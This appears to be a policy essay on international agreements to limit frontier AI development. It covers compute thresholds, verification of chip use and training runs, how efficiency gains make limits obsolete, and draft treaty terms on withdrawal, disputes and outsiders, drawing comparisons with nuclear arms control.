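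Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI traced 78 percent of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent. It looked for large sites through public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail, especially if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips. Before 1991, the IAEA was similarly weak at finding hidden nuclear activity.

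Inspectors could check declared training runs by comparing a data centre's total chip-hours with the chip-hours its records account for. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Its records account for 6.9 million, and inspectors confirm those records by rerunning a sample of the jobs. That leaves 300,000 chip-hours unexplained, so an undeclared training run that needs 2 million cannot have taken place there. But ten such data centres would have 3 million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across a whole country.

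Hardware that reports its own use would make this bookkeeping more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, so the whole process would take about five and a half to eight years. Ansari argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find later. The IAEA works to a similar standard.

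Devices outside the chip could come sooner, because technicians can attach some of them to existing equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, though further checks tighten that limit considerably. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect raw evidence of how a group of chips is working when the two sides do not trust each other's processors. The paper does not cover undeclared chips.

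Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often make up for immature technology. If inspectors could visit every large data centre, count the chips and install cameras, an agreement would not have to wait for new hardware. But this replaces an engineering problem with a political one, because governments would have to let a rival's inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities.

### How fear of spying and demand for access feed each other

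Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks these problems make one another worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold, a level of training compute above which a rule applies. They would not have to stop the run, only to declare it and let the other side monitor it. He then describes a loop:

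1. Each government fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts what the other side can see.
2. With less information, each is less sure that the other is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in each country use this doubt to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

Better AI monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach, because software that is better at finding violations is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data. A rival might use a series of reports on chip use, for example, to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or records of breakdowns to judge how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored records using the AI systems available in ten years.

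Each step in the loop has happened in nuclear negotiations, but governments have also found ways out. They left underground tests out of the 1963 ban, and the United States gave up its demand to inspect any missile-related site. Governments negotiating over AI could get out of the loop in similar ways if the agreement covered less or if each of them had to accept whatever it demanded of the others. They would then be less certain about whatever the agreement left out.

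Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that a monitoring system should separate the one fact inspectors need from everything else they might learn. The inspected country should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The covers that hid warhead designs during New START inspections were a simple version of this. For AI, a secure device might confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold without revealing the model or the data.

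He acknowledges that although researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, nobody has shown that a whole agreement could work this way against a determined state. Some information will always escape, and intelligence agencies can combine it with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data.

Filterability is worth pursuing because it addresses the fear that starts the loop. But it would help mainly at declared sites and do little to find hidden ones. It would also be harder to trust than a cover over a warhead, which any inspector can understand at a glance. Few legislators could judge whether an encrypted report from a chip was genuine, so opponents could cast doubt on it.

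Daley proposes addressing that problem through joint testing before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban's monitoring system. AI researchers would have to work much faster, but they could start without a treaty.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI development. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists this among the main differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Private development makes an agreement harder to reach, because companies with a lot to lose can lobby against it, and somewhat harder to verify, because they have trade secrets to protect. Nuclear agreements have had to deal with commercial interests too. The IAEA inspects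 commercial nuclear plants, and the nuclear powers opened some of their own to inspection so that other countries' industries would not feel disadvantaged. Companies' many employees might also help with verification by reporting violations.

The civilian value of AI is a bigger obstacle. A government saves money when it scraps a missile, but it may give up economic growth and medical advances if it limits AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that economic competition would drive AI development even if countries restrained their military rivalry. This makes an agreement harder to reach and especially hard to sustain, because governments would give up more by limiting AI as it becomes more useful.

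The NPT promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and some researchers propose that countries accepting limits on AI should likewise receive a share of its benefits. But a power station can run on uranium enriched far below weapons grade, and inspectors can measure the enrichment level. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty also used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can yet show in advance whether an AI model will prove harmful. An agreement can count chips and computing operations instead, but these are only a rough guide to what a model can do.

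Software is also easy to copy. The INF Treaty's inspectors could watch crews destroy a missile and know that it was gone, but a developer who deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors may have another copy on a disk elsewhere. This makes an agreement harder to verify, and harder to sustain after a serious violation, because the violator cannot convincingly return to compliance. Daley concludes that monitoring has to detect a forbidden training run while it is under way. The United States had years to respond to the 9M729, but the parties to an AI agreement might have only weeks or months to respond to a violation.

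The most serious difference may be that whoever leads in AI could stay ahead for good. Daley thinks an agreement to declare training runs makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that expects to win the race permanently has little reason to warn its rival, so that expectation mainly makes an agreement harder to reach. Nuclear arms control had a firmer basis, because by the time of the SALT talks each superpower could destroy the other whatever the other did.

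A pause might erode the leader's advantage less than the leader fears. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the country that is behind catches up partly by learning from the leader. It has less left to learn as the gap closes, so a leader that stops keeps its advantage for longer than the size of its lead would suggest. But if both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, either could cheat and catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly. The other would then have less time to respond, so a lead that made the pause acceptable at the start would not be enough to sustain it.

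Nobody knows whether an advantage in AI would last. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and Soviet spies had penetrated the bomb project despite its secrecy. If AI secrets leak as easily, the leading country has more to gain from an agreement than it may think. But governments act on what they expect, so a mistaken belief that a lead is permanent could prevent an agreement just as a permanent lead could.

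## How could an AI agreement avoid being overtaken or abandoned?

An AI agreement could fail even if every government kept its word, because better algorithms could let developers build dangerous models without exceeding the agreed limit. It could also fail because one government withdraws, as happened with the ABM Treaty. Negotiators can write terms that guard against both problems, but every such term has drawbacks, and one that helps with one problem can make the other worse.

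### How fast would a compute limit age?

As researchers find better methods, training a model of the same capability takes fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations to train today will take C ÷ gᵗ after t years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about six. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To measure the effect of training compute, it compares models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share the same training methods. It attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. On this scale, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, and better methods add 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raises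 capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

The table shows how many operations a developer would need in future for a capability that takes 10²⁶ today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Earlier estimate, which Scher and Thiergart use | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
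| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, looking only at the most efficient models of each period | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that the limit does not age. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. If so, someone with few chips would gain less from them, and the limit would age more slowly than the table suggests.

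The calculation also assumes that progress continues at the same pace, but it could speed up as AI does more of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half, because a company with more productive researchers also has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. In one of the paper's models, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Halving research computing would then slow progress by about 27 percent, so an agreement that also limited research computing would keep its training limit useful for longer.

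In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that a limit of 10²⁶ training operations is already too high. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that since June the company had recommended 10²⁵ instead (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). The LessWrong post backslashN's Shortform (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. A reply noted that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more.

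One company's figures for one year can't confirm a sixfold rate. But McCandlish also said that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If he is right, the same limit lets some developers build better models than others. In an agreement between the United States and China, the country with better algorithms would benefit from an equal limit, and the other might demand a higher one for itself.

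### What it would take to keep a limit up to date

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a limit has to fall by about 14 percent a month to keep covering the same capability. Governments could not negotiate a new treaty that often, so they would have to give a standing body the power to change the limit.

That body would need evidence from inside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed measuring how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing among different uses. It plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. The body would also have to test models, but METR's latest review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities most useful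 for AI research are getting harder to measure.

An agreement could also limit a measure that goes out of date more slowly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree on a series of loss levels and promise not to go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient training method lowers the loss, so a developer could not use it to get around the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers measuring loss much better than measuring compute alone.

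Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stop at the permitted loss and put its effort into reinforcement learning.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent. Dean and Larsen concede that companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic record-keeping method, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. Companies could also relabel their research, so *How should we define “capabilities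 activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends counting doubtful work as capabilities research. Both proposals are about regulating companies. In an agreement between governments, auditors would also have to consider that a state might help its companies falsify the records.

### Finke's five-year agreement

Most people who want to limit AI expect to lift the limits once developers can proceed safely. Finke looked for precedents in nine earlier agreements, including START I, the 1922 naval treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None defined a goal that, once met, would allow the parties to end the agreement. Their exit terms mainly dealt with governments that wanted to leave before the goal was met.

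Finke calls an event that would raise the limit a "relaxation condition" and compares several candidates. A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with the danger, and companies that expected no renewal could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that stronger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

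A limit tied to progress in safety research would follow the danger most closely, but experts do not agree on how much progress would be enough to raise it. Finke describes one test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. If governments had made the first result the condition for raising the limit, they would have raised it too soon.

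Finke proposes imposing the compute limit immediately and settling the conditions for relaxing it later. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to do research before they agreed on any cuts.

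This would let governments sign before experts reach a consensus. But a government that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposal until the deadline passed, without announcing a withdrawal. Finke also plans only for raising the limit, not lowering it. If the computing needed for a given model falls sixfold a year, a limit left unchanged for five years would by then permit models that today would need 7,776 times as much computing as the limit allows.

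A party could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on one scenario, in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when building began would be free of the limit by the time it finished. This works only if they detect the construction immediately, and four months would be too long if construction became faster.

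If there were no such outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the naval treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty is a poor precedent for leaving the clause out, since it had one and Japan used it.

### A draft with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some leading models had already exceeded by 2025. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about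 $500,000 worth in 2025) at a monitored site.

The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. If training became six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 4.6 × 10²³ after three years, and those 16 chips could do that in less than a year. Such a training run would be illegal, but inspectors would have trouble finding it. Lowering the limit further would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues reject.

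They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method in secret.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would test permitted models to find out whether developers were getting better results from the same amount of computing. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

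| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with an optional two more | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Revising the limit | Upwards, when the parties accept the conditions | Up or down, with American and Chinese approval after thirty days |
| Leaving | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the country gives up its large chip clusters |
| Accusations | No procedure | An answer within five days; the council decides on inspections and penalties |
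| Outsiders | Members may leave to stay ahead | Non-members get no AI chips; sanctions, and force as a last resort |

### A new president, a suspicious building and a rising outsider

Suppose a new American president takes office on 20 January 2029 and immediately gives notice of withdrawal. The United States would be free of the agreement on 20 May under Finke's terms, or the following January under those of Scher and colleagues. Both dates fall well within a four-year term, so no successor would have a chance to revoke the notice.

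Scher and colleagues propose a stronger barrier to withdrawal. A country that left would have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable, and it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. But the rule depends on the departing government's compliance, and a president who left to win the AI race would be unlikely to give up the country's data centres first. The rule could also discourage governments from joining.

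Suppose American satellites photograph what looks like an undeclared data centre in China. Under the draft, China would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain the building within five days, far quicker than the INF Treaty's procedure, which left the parties arguing for years. If the answer did not satisfy the United States, it could ask the council for an inspection within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus and China is a member, so China could block both the inspection and any finding against it.

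The United States could then impose sanctions or, with "credible evidence", take what the draft calls protective actions, from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The council would review these actions afterwards. The formal procedure could end within days, leaving the United States to choose between sanctions, an attack and doing nothing. Finke's proposal, which is mainly about exit, has no procedure for this case. The accuser could complain publicly or give notice of withdrawal, and Finke expects damage to a violator's reputation to be the main deterrent.

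The third danger is that a country outside the agreement catches up. The ABM and INF treaties ended partly because of countries that had not signed them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next competitor would need a couple of years. Finke would let members leave the agreement to stay ahead, which would protect their lead but restart the race.

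Scher and colleagues propose keeping AI chips away from those outside the agreement. This would work well at first because few companies make the chips, but it would get harder as training became more efficient. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 280 in two years. Their last resort is force, which members would be least able to use against an outsider with nuclear weapons.

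### What the remedies would cost

Wider membership would reduce the danger from outsiders, but if many countries had to agree, one government could easily block a decision, as has happened at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's conferences. Scher and colleagues avoid this by letting the council amend the agreement for everyone, so other countries would have to accept changes that only the United States and China had approved. They might agree to this in return for chips and AI services, a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's.

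Automatic revision would make it harder for one government to weaken a limit by doing nothing. The treaty could lower the limit every month unless both the United States and China voted to stop. But negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress in advance. If they assumed threefold a year and it turned out to be sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. If they made the opposite mistake, it would be eight times too low and would restrict harmless work. Each reduction would also bring smaller companies and universities under the rules, and they would probably lobby against the next one.

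A standing dispute body could use the same principle. An inspection could go ahead unless the council agreed to stop it, much as the Iran deal's sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Governments would worry about rivals using inspections to spy or to disrupt their companies. The limit of 20 inspections a year in each country, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would help with this. I still expect a government would refuse entry to a site it considered vital, but it would then have to break the treaty openly.

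Graduated responses would give the accuser more options between a complaint and an attack. The draft lists extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions. Pausing chip deliveries could also help, because the supplier could resume them when the dispute was over. But mild penalties may not deter a government that expects a large advantage from cheating.

Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's AI chips. The switches would discourage either country from leaving or cheating. But they could also be dangerous, because in a crisis each government would be tempted to use its switch first, for the same reason that governments are tempted to attack an enemy's vulnerable missiles.

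Domestic laws could make an agreement harder to abandon. If Congress wrote the limits into law, they would stay in force until Congress repealed them, even if a president left the treaty. But legislatures often revise laws slowly, so a number in a statute may become outdated. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it described the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point, and it now recommends a tenth of that.

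Informal pledges don't need 67 votes in the Senate, and governments can revise them quickly. But a new president can also drop them quickly, as the Iran deal showed. They are most likely to last when each government would want to keep its promise even if the other stopped, as with notices of missile launches. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to their proposed treaty that starts with informal pledges. The United States and China would first declare certain uses of AI off limits, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other before large training runs, and only then agree to binding limits.

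### What governments and companies have promised so far

The existing pledges are at the weakest end of this range. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and involves no other country. In December, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Working with those auditors could give companies some practice at opening their records, as any treaty would require them to do. But the accord does not limit how capable the companies' models may become.

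Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Like missile-launch notices, the alerts require little of the sender and are useful to everyone, but neither the United States nor China signed the call.

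Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). No government has to act on his request. A UN framework could have the widest membership of any of these, but the more countries take part, the harder it will be to agree on anything strict.

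The United States and China have less to build on. Scher and colleagues mention a 2024 agreement between the two countries to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but it does not limit how either country develops AI. None of the four points in the Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 was about AI.

### Is a binding agreement premature?

Many people would not want a binding agreement even if it could last. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would delay useful technology, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets and impose costs on industry. Governments could also misuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could concentrate far more power in the hands of whoever controlled it. That is a good argument if superintelligence is close, but much weaker if it is decades away or impossible, because the surveillance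 would begin immediately.

Some opponents would rather build defences against dangerous uses of AI, or use AI to speed up safety research so that a short pause would be enough. Others distrust the companies that ask for rules. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture". The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The same objection would apply equally to a treaty whose limits the leading companies had helped to choose.

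The argument that an agreement would be premature is strongest against fixed limits on computing. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, and governments could spend years negotiating a limit that was out of date when they signed it. But waiting would make an agreement harder to enforce. Chips are spreading to more places, and governments may build secret data centres. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, an agreement would also have to control who runs it, which would take much more intrusive checks.

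Requiring notice of large training runs would be a reasonable first step for governments that are unsure about the danger. It would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small, and it would give officials some practice at checking each other's declarations. The requirement would still need a revisable threshold, because one set at 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.
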